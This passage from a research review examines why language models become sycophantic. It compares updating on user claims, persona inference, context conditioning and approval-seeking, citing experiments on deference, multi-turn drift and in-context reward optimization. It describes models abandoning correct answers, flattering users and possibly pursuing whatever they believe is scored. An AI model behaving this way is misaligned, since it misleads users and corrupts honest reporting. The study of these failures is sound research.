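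The assumption that errors are evenly spread matters because the wrong options in the experiment were tempting. If 40% of the source's errors fall on D, the ratios between D and the right answer drop to about 0.63, 2.5 and 22.5. The 90% source should still change the model's choice, but an endorsement from the 20% source counts slightly against D. The model's starting confidence matters too. If errors are evenly spread, a model that gives 0.40 to the right answer and 0.30 to D should switch when the 20% source endorses D. A switch therefore doesn't prove bad reasoning unless one knows how sure the model was. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for whether an update is warranted, and do not assume that models follow it.

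A user who says only "I believe the answer is D" provides no track record. To justify switching in the example, the model would have to assume that the user is right at least 64% of the time on questions like this one. A model that switches may have overestimated the user's accuracy. It may also have estimated that accuracy correctly, at 50% say, and switched to gain approval. Switching would then lower its expected accuracy from 0.57 to 0.32, which it would accept if it valued the extra approval at more than 0.25. Both models would give the same answer, so showing that a model gives users too much weight doesn't show which of these is the reason.

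### Resisting users and accepting corrections

A model could be less sycophantic because it judges claims better, or because it rarely changes its mind. To find out which, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models initially got wrong and had the user or a credible source endorse the right answer. These questions made up half of the new set. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's position 78% of the time and the credible source's 98% of the time. Opus 5 adopted them 21% and 27% of the time, respectively.

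These rates cover both true and false claims. Even if Sonnet 5 accepted every true claim from the user, it must have accepted at least 56% of the false ones to reach 78% overall. Opus 5 rejected at least 46% of the credible source's true claims, since it can have accepted at most 54% of them even if it rejected all the false ones. Much of its resistance to users therefore seems to be a general reluctance to change its answer.

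The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts. One told the model to avoid being overly agreeable, and another told it to put truthfulness above user approval. They also tried adjusting the internal activity of the two open-weight models. These measures reduced deference to credible sources as well as to users. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones. This comparison is more informative than the one between Opus and Sonnet because it changes one model's instructions and so holds its knowledge fixed.

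If a separate desire for approval caused deference to users, an instruction about users should leave deference to professors largely intact. But the professor's opinion appeared in the user's message, and a model told to treat the user's claims as hypotheses might reasonably discount the user's report of a professor's opinion too. Some of the correlation could therefore come from models applying the instruction broadly. This objection applies less to the lookup tool's results, which the model received directly.

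Another set of results in the same paper fits the updating account less well. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two older and much smaller models, received messages in which the user expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by the wrong option. A wish is no evidence about which option is right. Yet it changed answers at least as often as a stated belief or doubt did:

| User's message | Llama, no instruction | Llama, told not to be overly agreeable | Qwen, no instruction | Qwen, told not to be overly agreeable |
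|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a belief or a doubt | 57% | 22% | 51% | 48% |
| Expresses a wish | 58% | 4% | 74% | 42% |
| Gives an argument | 90% | 79% | 72% | 70% |

The figures are the percentages of initially correct answers that the model gave up. The instruction greatly reduced the effect of wishes in both models and had little effect on arguments, which suggests that wishes and arguments influence a model in partly different ways. The response to wishes could be approval-seeking, a trained habit, or obedience to a message that reads much like an instruction, such as "Please let it be D." None of these involves updating on evidence about the answer. The wish results cover only these two small models, so the frontier models might respond differently.

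### Hiding the answer from the user

When a user states a belief, the same person usually makes the claim and reads the reply. To separate these roles, Shapira and colleagues kept the user's false claim in the prompt and changed who would see the answer. In the user-visible condition, the system prompt told the model that the user would receive its reply and might respond. In the private-grader condition, it told the model that only an independent grader would see the reply and that the user could never find out what it said. If a model gives wrong answers to please the user, it should give them less often when the user can't see them.

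The researchers marked each condition with an arbitrary tag and swapped the tags' meanings across prompts, so that neither tag could influence the answers by itself. They also asked the models separately who would receive the reply, whether the user could respond, and whether correctness or approval determined the score, because finding no difference between conditions would mean little if the models had ignored or misunderstood them.

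Shapira and colleagues gave the models a second decision alongside the factual question. Choosing RELAY earned points only if the user received the reply, while choosing SAFE earned a fixed number of points either way. In two versions, RELAY offered 0.8 points against 0.4 for SAFE, or 0.7 against 0.2, so RELAY was better if the user would see the reply and SAFE was better otherwise. In the other two, RELAY offered 0.3 against 0.5, or 0.2 against 0.6, so SAFE was always better. The second pair would show whether a model chose RELAY whenever the user would see the reply, regardless of the points. Shapira and colleagues report that the models understood who would see the reply and used that information when it mattered.

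Even so, the user's false claim changed the models' answers by similar amounts in both conditions. This is evidence against the kind of approval-seeking in which a model values the user's good opinion for its own sake and will give a wrong answer to get it. It also shows that most of the shift in this experiment has another cause, such as updating on the claim or a habit triggered by the phrase "I believe". It is weaker evidence about personas, because both system prompts describe the same factual evaluation and so suggest a similar kind of assistant.

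The test can't detect a model that pursues whatever it believes is being scored. Both system prompts said that only factual correctness counted and that the user's reactions would never affect the score or any training. A model trying to get the best score would aim for the correct answer in both conditions and show no difference between them. The same model might flatter the user if it believed the user's approval determined the score.

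Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, come closer to that case. They put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open-weight models and presented the user's opinion in 21 ways. In one version the user added "I will be evaluating your response", and in another "I always trust AI expertise". A model that seeks approval should defer more to the user who will evaluate it, but accuracy differed by at most 0.02 between the two versions. The wording leaves some doubt about what this means, because the user may be evaluating whether the answer is correct. The sentence could therefore give the model more reason to be accurate as well as more reason to seek approval.

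Both experiments also differ greatly from the bicycle-shop conversation. A single letter or a short factual answer has no room for compliments or softened criticism, and a model that gave approval only a small weight could reject a false fact and still flatter a weak plan. The user has not reacted to a series of earlier replies, so the model has had no chance to learn what this person likes.

### The extra weight that users get

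If a model is inferring a persona, following a trained habit or seeking approval, it should give a user's unsupported belief more weight than a neutral third party's. Updating can explain this difference only if the user seems more credible. The user might, because "I asked someone else, and they said" is hearsay from a person who may not have thought about the question.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured how much more weight models give a prediction when it comes from the user, using questions that involve more judgment. They asked models for the probability that a conversation would end in a certain way, that an action was moral, or that people in a particular country would find it acceptable. Each prompt contained either no opinion, a prediction from a named third party, or the same prediction from the user. The researchers measured changes in the models' answers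 in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that changes near 0% or 100% could be compared with changes near 50%.

| Model | Change when a third party holds the opinion | Further change when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

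A change of 1.16 moves a probability from 50% to 76%, while a change of 0.08 moves it to 52%. The user had some extra influence on every model, but very little on the two commercial ones. In GPT-4o-mini, a third party's opinion produced about four fifths of the total change. Part of that change could still be deference to the user, since Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning one person's view without an opposing one may suggest that the user shares it.

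They also checked whether the models' estimates were consistent with one another. Each model gave its probability for an outcome X before learning some new fact E, and its probability for E if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule then determines what its probability for X should be once it knows E:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [ P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X) ]

For example, a model might give X a probability of 0.40, and give E a probability of 0.60 if X is true and 0.30 if X is false. After learning E, it should then give X a probability of 0.57. If it gives 0.70, its error is 0.13. The models were often inconsistent even when the prompt contained no opinion, with typical errors from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral.

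Adding the user's opinion generally increased the error when a model's estimate was already too high and reduced it when the estimate was too low. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rose by 0.10 in the first case and fell by 0.10 in the second. Much of this is arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must increase its error. The benchmark also doesn't treat the user's opinion as evidence, so it counts any weight a model gives that opinion as an error, including weight the opinion deserves. More usefully, the experiment found that these models mishandled evidence when there was no user to agree with. Giving a user's opinion too much weight could be another case of the same weakness.

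Other comparisons suggest that models treat claims from users differently from claims from other sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models the same wrong answers to trivia questions, attributed either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure". The verified source overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of the models, and had more effect than the user in most of them. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini-3.1-Pro responded to neither. The wording makes the source sound more certain as well as more authoritative, but a gap of 20 to 50 percentage points remained in three models when the prompt identified the speaker and then quoted an identical claim for both.

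Kumar and Chopra conclude that source deference and user agreement are not interchangeable, and they add evidence from interventions inside the models. Their prompt results don't contradict those of Shapira and colleagues, because a model can update on both kinds of claim while treating one as more reliable than the other.

The effects of claimed expertise are harder to fit into the updating account. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's opinion had a strong effect and the user's stated level of expertise almost none. (It also compared first-person opinions with the same opinions from a third party, and Seo and colleagues summarize the result as more sycophancy in the first person.) Seo and colleagues also found that accuracy varied by at most 0.02 between users who called themselves experts and users who said they were not. But accuracy fell by 0.16 when an unnamed outside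 expert endorsed a wrong answer. A model that weighs testimony should respond to expertise in both cases, unless it discounts what users say about themselves. A habit of responding to the user's opinion, whoever the user is, would explain the pattern more simply.

Other results from Seo and colleagues do look like updating. Users who were very sure had more influence, and models deferred more on harder questions. On science and technology, models gave up 47% of their correct answers to the hardest questions after hearing a wrong opinion, against 11% for the easiest. Updating would produce this pattern because a model with a weaker belief should be easier to move. But approval-seeking would produce it too, because a model loses less expected accuracy by agreeing when it is unsure of its own answer.

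### What speakers take for granted

The most effective wording that Seo and colleagues tried was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, average accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28. They acknowledge that this wording may change the task. The first sentence states what "we" think and the second asks for it, so a model that answers X could be answering the question literally, without judging whether X is true.

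Pragmatics, the study of how people use and interpret language in context, offers a more general explanation of this kind. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. "My sister is picking me up" presupposes that the speaker has a sister, and a listener who didn't know this will normally accept it without comment. Linguists call this accommodation. It makes conversation efficient but can let a false assumption pass unchallenged. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, propose that models fail to challenge harmful beliefs because they accommodate what speakers take for granted. Epistemic vigilance is the opposing habit of checking whether to believe what a speaker says. Shapira and colleagues also describe factual sycophancy as a lapse in this vigilance.

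Models often accept false presuppositions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines this in political questions, varying the words that introduce the assumption and how probable the scenario is. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) gave questions about health, science and general knowledge to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models were 2% to 11% more accurate than models without that step, but still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions. How strongly the user expressed the presupposition also affected their answers.

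Accommodation is a form of conditioning, since it does not require predicting how the user will react. It also covers cases that approval-seeking explains poorly. For example, someone who asks a health question based on a false assumption has not asked for agreement and would presumably welcome a correction. Training could still have strengthened accommodation if raters preferred answers that went straight to the question, in which case the habit would have a social origin.

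In the bicycle shop example, the user could ask "How many mechanics will I need once I have 300 subscribers?" or "Do you think I'll get 300 subscribers?" A model that accommodates should challenge the forecast less often after the first question, which takes it for granted. An approval-seeker has more reason to endorse the forecast after the second, when the user wants a yes. Accommodation could explain why the forecast goes unchallenged for ten turns, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model's verdict rises from "risky" to "excellent", because the user already took the forecast for granted in the first message.

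## Studies of how accumulated context changes agreement

The verdict on the bicycle shop can rise from "risky" to "excellent" only if something accumulates in the conversation, such as the user's repeated claims, facts about the user, the assistant's own earlier compliments, or a record of which replies the user welcomed. A model that optimizes for this user's approval needs that record, or at least some facts from which to infer the user's tastes. A model that is only conditioning on context could become more agreeable in response to any of the four. A study can therefore help distinguish the two by lengthening the context without adding any sign of what the user likes and measuring whether agreement still rises.

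### Two weeks of ordinary use

Jain and colleagues took the conversation histories of 38 students, who had sent an average of 90 queries each to GPT-4.1 Mini, and placed each history before a new request for advice. They adapted ten requests from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had faulted the writer in all ten cases. In one, the writer went to a hotel during a 17-hour layover and left behind a friend who had no visa to leave the airport. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest the writer had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

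Besides the full histories, the researchers tried two other kinds of context. One was a memory profile, which summarized the user's personality in up to 20 sentences. The other was filler with no details about the user, made by joining unrelated conversations until they were as long as the user's history. These conversations came from UltraChat, a dataset of exchanges generated by ChatGPT, mostly about factual questions and writing tasks.

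| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with filler | Change with the user's history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−0.6) | (+2.1) | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | (+4.9) | (+2.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | (−6.3) |

The changes are in percentage points, and those in brackets were not statistically significant. The regression accounted for gender and politics, so the figures for histories and profiles strictly describe only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals. Neither gender nor politics had a significant effect.

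Filler exchanges from UltraChat raised agreement in three of the five models, made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 4 and lowered agreement in GPT-5.1. Optimizing for the user's approval can't easily explain the three increases, because the exchanges don't show how this particular user takes criticism, even if some contain thanks or praise. A general tendency to please doesn't explain the increases well either, since it should be just as strong without any context, unless a long context weakened whatever was restraining it.

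One possible explanation is persona inference. The filler shows an assistant obligingly answering one request after another, and an obliging assistant may be less likely to tell someone that they behaved badly. In the real histories, the assistant's replies came from GPT-4.1 Mini, which had the highest rate of sycophancy without context, so the other four models had replies from a more agreeable model in their context. Updating on claims is a less plausible explanation, because the filler didn't mention these ten quarrels and the histories presumably didn't either. Long contexts may also make some models worse at giving advice. Llama 4 Scout produced nonsense after 55% of the filler contexts and 38% of the histories. The researchers excluded those cases, but the quality of the remaining replies could still have suffered.

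Comparing the histories with the filler, rather than with an empty context, shows what the user's own material adds. The two differ by less than three points for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5.1 they differ by nearly 14 points, because filler made it more critical and real histories did not. Something in the histories apparently affected GPT-5.1, but they contain claims, personal facts, reactions and earlier replies, so the comparison can't show which of these had the effect.

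The memory profiles had much larger effects, and they contained neither the assistant's earlier replies nor the user's reactions to them. However, they came with a prompt telling the model to use the personality traits in its response, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. An optimizer could also use a profile, for example by predicting that a sensitive person would dislike being blamed. If the models did this, one might expect agreement to depend on how accurate their picture of the user was. Participants rated how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini described their personalities, and the ratings did not significantly predict agreement. This is only weak evidence against optimization, because an accurate picture of some users would show that they prefer frankness.

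Facts about the user did matter for what Jain and colleagues call perspective sycophancy, which is reflecting a user's viewpoint too closely. Participants compared explanations of political topics written with and without their history. Including the history did not by itself significantly change how closely the explanations matched their views, but the match was closer when the model described their politics more accurately. For each additional point of accuracy on a five-point scale, the match rose by 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini, on a scale from one to four. This result fits both readings, because a model needs information about a user's politics to reflect them, whether it is optimizing for approval or conditioning on context.

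These results concern how a long history affects the answer to an unrelated question. Jain and colleagues did not track agreement turn by turn, and no user pressed for a particular verdict.

### Claims that pile up

The user in the bicycle-shop conversation keeps expressing confidence in the plan. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to compare the effects of stating wrong opinions in one round and over several. The repeated opinions produced more sycophancy in all three models. This could happen if a model treats each repetition as new evidence, or if it treats persistence as a sign of how much the user wants agreement.

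A user's claim can also lose its attribution over a long interaction. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a way to measure this in assistants that keep a memory between chats. After the first chat, an automated judge finds the user's claim in the stored memory, then checks whether the claim affects answers to later questions that do not ask for agreement. One score records whether the attribution has weakened, for example from "the user expects 300 subscribers" to "the shop will have 300 subscribers". A model could then repeat the forecast without considering who would be pleased to hear it.

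### The assistant's own earlier answers

By turn seven the bicycle-shop transcript also contains several compliments from the assistant. An experimenter can measure the effect of an earlier answer by replaying a fixed transcript and editing only the assistant's turn. Huang and Zhang did this with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). Each replay contained a question, an answer in the assistant's turn, and a request to answer again. In some replays the user added a line of pushback before the request, and a matched control was identical except that it omitted that line.

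Most of the questions were about whether the narrator of a short moral story had done something wrong. Huang and Zhang first gave each model each story 21 times to measure how often it gave each verdict. They then planted verdicts in the assistant's turn, including ones the model seldom gave. Suppose a model calls an action wrong 80% of the time when it has no earlier answer in context, and the planted verdict is that the action is acceptable. If the planted verdict had no effect, the model would switch to "wrong" 80% of the time. Averaged over nine models, planting a verdict without reasons cut switching to 0.53 of the rate expected if it had no effect, or about 42% in this example. Adding a paragraph of reasons cut it to between 0.37 and 0.40 of that rate, or about 31%.

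These controls included no pushback and no reaction for the assistant to seek, so the earlier answer had its effect without any approval. But this anchoring works in both directions, so "risky" at turn one should restrain the drift toward praise, while "strong" at turn seven should help sustain it. The assistant's earlier turns can therefore better explain why flattery continues than why it starts.

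A rationale planted in the assistant's turn gave little more protection against pushback than a bare verdict. When the user stated the opposite view, the rationale lowered the effect of the pushback by an average of 3.1 points more than the verdict alone. In arithmetic, user challenges to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dislodged a wrong planted answer less when it came with a full derivation containing one error than when it came without the derivation. A flattering reply that gives reasons may also be harder to undo than one that only calls a plan "excellent".

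The replays also show why a change of answer after pushback is not always deference. When Huang and Zhang planted a verdict that the model seldom gave, most models returned to their usual verdict under pushback, almost regardless of what the user said. An experimenter who saw only the transcript might count this as deference, though the model was largely going back to what it would have said anyway.

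Pushback that stated the opposite verdict had quite different effects from pushback that only challenged the answer. A fairly confident opposing opinion changed GPT-5 Mini's verdicts by 38.1 points beyond the control, while a mild challenge changed them by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with changes of 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the challenge. Across ten models, the ranking by how much each model yielded to one type was almost unrelated to the ranking for the other, with an average correlation of −0.01. Both types express dissatisfaction, so if the models differed mainly in how much they sought approval, the same models should have yielded to both. But when the models had to answer yes or no, the correlation rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how the researchers handled a tendency to say "no" under pressure.

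Huang and Zhang studied a single exchange of this kind. For longer exchanges, *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) summarizes SycEval as finding that a model that has yielded to a user once often keeps agreeing in later turns. Anthropic has also used real conversations to test whether Claude can correct course after a conversation has drifted. In conversations like these, the transcript contains both the user's reactions and the assistant's earlier agreement, so either could cause a failure to recover.

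### A model of accumulating evidence

If each earlier reply is evidence about which character is speaking, we should be able to predict how many replies it takes to change a model's behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested such a prediction with prompts containing up to 128 pre-written exchanges. In each exchange, a user asks whether a statement is something the assistant would say, and the assistant answers yes or no as a particular persona would. The five personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the same persona would.

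They combined the examples with activation steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. To find the pattern for a persona, one subtracts the average activity on contrasting prompts from the average activity on prompts that match the persona. Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence and steering as a change in the model's prior belief, and add the two together:

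log odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the log odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of their evidence. The steering strength is m, and a converts it into log odds. If α were zero, every example would multiply the odds by the same factor, as each warm reply did in the mixture calculation. When α is positive, later examples change the odds less.

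Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, with no steering. The persona starts with a probability of about 0.2%. Four examples raise it to 2%, 16 to 12%, 36 to 50%, 64 to 88% and 100 to 98%. The evidence accumulates smoothly, and even slows down, yet the behaviour changes little at first and then changes fast. The tipping point comes where the log odds are zero:

N at the tipping point = [ −(b + a × m) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

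Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would lower the tipping point in the example from 36 examples to 16. A small change in the prompt or the steering can therefore have a large effect if the model is close to the tipping point, and almost none if it is far away. Similarly, Huang and Zhang found that pushback had effects nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts were fairly evenly split than on stories where all 21 verdicts agreed.

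Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants using some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at other strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas, and the correlation for the tipping points was 0.97. They also found similar patterns beyond personas, on a task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

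This is good evidence for conditioning when someone other than the model supplies the examples. No user in these prompts rewards the psychopathic answers, so the model has no approval to pursue, and the number of examples alone predicts when it will adopt the character. A similar number of flattering exchanges might well make a model flatter its user.

In the experiment, every answer matched the persona because the researchers wrote the transcript that way. In a live conversation, the model writes its own replies. If the model is a good predictor, these replies cause no overall drift, so the user's reactions matter too. The fit doesn't show how a model uses a reaction such as a thank-you. It is also based on small models and on concepts with only two options, and it describes a model's average behaviour better than its individual answers.

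A model that optimizes for approval can also produce an S-shaped curve. In the earlier example of such a model, the expected approval for praise started 0.25 below that for criticism and was 0.33 above it by turn ten. Suppose the log odds of the model choosing praise are ten times this difference, so that it usually picks the option with the higher expected approval. The chance of praise is then 8% at the first turn, 50% at the second, 73% at the third and 97% at the tenth. A researcher could fit this curve quite well with an equation for accumulating evidence, even though the model chose its replies for their expected approval.

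### Personas that fade

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that models' assigned personas weakened, rather than strengthened, over long dialogues. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character, and others used ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. They cut each dialogue at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

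As the dialogues grew longer, the models became less faithful to their characters in knowledge, style and consistency. The decline was faster when the user was asking for practical help. At the start, for example, Gemma 3 playing Lestat answered a question about how to hurt someone, but after 102 rounds it refused. The replies became more like those of the same model with no persona, and by the end there were 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the two. The dialogues were well within the models' context windows, so the instruction to play the character was still in the text. The decline was smaller in larger models, but it still occurred.

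Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the persona description, so the model's strong default takes over. Inference about the speaker could also contribute, since someone who wants a shortbread recipe is usually talking to an ordinary assistant, and each out-of-character reply is further evidence of one. Either way, accumulated replies don't automatically entrench a persona, so explaining drift toward flattery requires identifying what sustains the flattering persona. In the bicycle-shop conversation, the user's warmth toward praise might sustain it, either as evidence of an agreeable assistant or as a reward.

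Fading can look like approval-seeking. Suppose a user begins by asking for blunt criticism and the model's default is gentler. As the request loses its influence, the replies will become kinder, even if the user never reacts to them. The bicycle-shop model instead drifts away from its default. It is critical at first without being told to be, so a return to its default should make it more cautious again.

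### What the shape of a drift curve can show

Every account of the drift predicts that agreement rises as a conversation goes on, so a rise alone isn't evidence for one account over another. Averaging across conversations can also make sudden changes look gradual. If ten conversations each switch from criticism to praise at a different turn between one and ten, the share giving praise rises by ten percentage points a turn.

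A plateau in praise is slightly more informative. Under persona inference, praise should level off at the warmest character that is plausible under the model, whereas an optimizer should level off when the approval gained from more praise no longer outweighs the loss of accuracy. Both could level off at the same amount of praise, and ratings can also plateau because the replies have reached the top of the judge's scale.

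When agreement jumps suddenly, the timing of the jump is more informative than the jump itself. If the model is updating a belief, the jump comes when enough evidence has accumulated, and inserting agreeable exchanges from another conversation should make it come sooner. If the model is optimizing for approval, the jump should follow a reaction that changes which reply looks best, such as the user's cool response at turn two. The timing is still not decisive, because a single revealing message can also push a belief past a threshold it was already near.

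If a model returned to its default behavior while the user still rewarded praise, that would be evidence against optimization, since an optimizing model would still have a reason to praise. It would suggest instead that the persona or the earlier claims no longer influenced the model. But even a model that had been optimizing for approval might return to its default if the context became so long that the user's reactions no longer affected its responses.

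Interpreting the curve from a live conversation requires curves from the same model under other conditions. Neutral filler of the same length would show how much of the rise comes from length alone, and a conversation with an impassive user would show how the model's own replies affect agreement. If agreement rose just as far with an impassive user, the user's approval could not be causing the rise. If it rose only with a warm user, the warmth would be necessary, but yoked feedback would still be needed to tell whether it worked as a reward or as a clue to who was speaking.

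## Demonstrations that models can optimize a signal given in context

The bicycle-shop model would need in-context reinforcement learning to optimize for approval. This is the ability to get better at earning a reward by using the earlier attempts and rewards in the context. Most tests of this ability use a reward that is much easier to read than a user's mood.

### Trying again with a score

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer the same question repeatedly. After each attempt, a program added the answer to the prompt, followed by a number marked "Reward", with no explanation of what was wrong with the answer. By the fiftieth attempt, the model could see 49 earlier answers and their scores. Before each attempt, the prompt included an instruction to give either an answer unlike any so far or one that would earn a higher reward.

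One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4.1 played the game and, under a separate prompt, scored each step by whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. In one of the paper's examples, an attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13 begins with 10 − 4 = 6, which scores 3, the top mark. The next step, 13 − 6 = 7, scores 0, because 7 and 9 can't make 24. A later attempt could therefore keep the first step and change the second to 13 − 9 = 4, then finish with 6 × 4 = 24.

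After 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, the model had solved 90% of them at least once. When it couldn't see its earlier answers, it solved 49%. Song and colleagues also compared the loop with two methods that rely on written comments. In Self-Refine the model criticizes its own answer before revising it, and in Reflexion it writes a reflection on the score.

| Task and measure | Independent attempts | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Earlier answers with scores |
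|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, problems solved | 49% | 47% | 44% | 90% |
| Simulated science experiments, best score out of 100 | 75 | 83 | 74 | 88 |
| Abstracts of unseen papers, overlap with the real abstract | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The loop did not win everywhere. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a reasoning model solved 83% with Self-Refine and 80% with scores.

The abstract-writing task is the best evidence that a model can learn from a numerical score alone. The model saw only the title of a paper published after its training data ended, and its score was the proportion of the real abstract's wording that it reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, while the loop kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59. This measure doesn't penalize extra words, so longer abstracts could account for some of the gain. Even then, the model would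 have learned from its context what raises the score.

### Removing or reversing the reward

The model might have improved just by seeing more of its own attempts. Song and colleagues tested this by setting every reward to zero, and performance fell. It also fell when the prompt contained only the last three attempts. They also tried asking for a different answer each time without giving rewards. The best of these answers were clearly worse than those from the full method, so variety and luck can't explain the gains either.

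*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) went further by also testing reversed rewards. The models sorted customers' messages into categories, such as "declined transfer" for a message about a failed bank transfer. After each answer, the researchers told the model in the next user message whether it was right and added "Good job!" or "You can do better!" Each customer message was new, so the model could not succeed just by repeating an old answer. On a set with 77 categories, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When the researchers removed or reversed the feedback, accuracy hardly rose.

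They also replaced the category names with meaningless labels so that the model couldn't guess a category from its name. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 0.8% to 27.6% on a set with 150 categories, but it did not improve without feedback. A model can therefore learn something from feedback in its context that it does not learn from the examples alone.

### Scores as labels

A defender of the conditioning reading can accept all these results. Training text includes product reviews with stars, essays with marks and forum posts with votes, so a good predictor learns what sort of text goes with a high score. The rewards in the prompt could work as labels of the same kind. Given a prompt for a higher reward, the model would then write the kind of answer that usually gets a high score, just as it would write a sonnet under the heading "Sonnet".

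Removing the rewards doesn't answer this objection, because it removes the labels too. Reversing the rewards doesn't answer it either, because if "Good job!" follows wrong answers, a model that treats praise as a label and a model that seeks praise should both give more wrong answers. These ablations rule out only the simpler explanation that the examples alone account for the results.

One of Monea and colleagues' results even supports the labelling explanation. With their simplest method, which kept all earlier attempts in the prompt, the model did not learn effectively. It succeeded when a program deleted every wrong answer, which made the prompt much like a list of correct examples to imitate. Monea and colleagues reply that the model still had to find those correct answers by trying. That does differ from being given them, but an optimizer should also learn from its failures, and these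 models mostly couldn't. With a second method, which showed the model a random tenth of its past attempts each time, the model kept some ability to learn when wrong answers were included.

The models in Song and colleagues' loop improved even though their context included their low-scoring answers. On the unseen abstracts, the model did better than its best earlier attempt, which it could not have done by copying that attempt exactly. However, copying with random changes could also raise scores gradually, without the model predicting how a change would affect them. Whenever a changed copy happened to score higher, it would become the best example to copy next.

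In Qwen3-32B, Song and colleagues also examined 2,048 attention heads, the components that control how much each part of the earlier text affects the next token. They used the same answers with randomly assigned scores of 1 or 10. In 597 heads, attention to an answer varied with its score, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among those heads, 348 attended more to low-scoring answers. The model evidently responds to failures as well as successes, but the measurement doesn't show whether it uses them to predict the score of a new answer or only to tell good examples from bad ones.

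The two explanations are difficult to tell apart when someone has asked for a high score, but their predictions differ more when nobody has. Suppose the context contains ten answers, five with a score of 2 and five with a score of 8. A model that continues the series should produce more of the same mixture, with an average score of about 5. A model that optimizes the score should favor answers that would score 8 or higher, even without being told to. The labelling explanation accounts for how a model could use the scores when someone requests a high one, but not why it would prefer high scores without that request.

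In the most relevant ablation, Song and colleagues removed the instructions and left only the task, the answers and the rewards. This version did less well than the two full versions of the method and a version that always asked for higher rewards, which suggests that some of the gain depended on the instructions. The ablation isn't a perfect test of whether a model optimizes without being asked, because the word "Reward" already hints that more is better.

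### Exploring or repeating

A model that learns from rewards also has to try things whose rewards it doesn't yet know. Researchers often study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses repeatedly among several machines with unknown average payouts. A player who settles on the first machine that pays may never find the best one, but continuing to test them all wastes money on the bad ones.

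*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems, with the rules and the history of play in the prompt. Monea and colleagues summarize the results as largely negative and say the one approach that worked would not carry over to more complicated problems. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes a 2025 study that traced poor exploration to greediness, a tendency to stay with whatever has given the highest reward so far, and frequency bias, a tendency to favour actions that already appear often in the context. The study also found that the models failed to act on knowledge they had.

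In the bicycle-shop conversation, a greedy model would respond to rewards but stop looking for better ones, so it might keep praising the plan without finding out whether the user would prefer help with the forecast. A model with a frequency bias would be conditioning on context. It would praise the plan because the transcript already contained a lot of praise, even if the user had never reacted to it.

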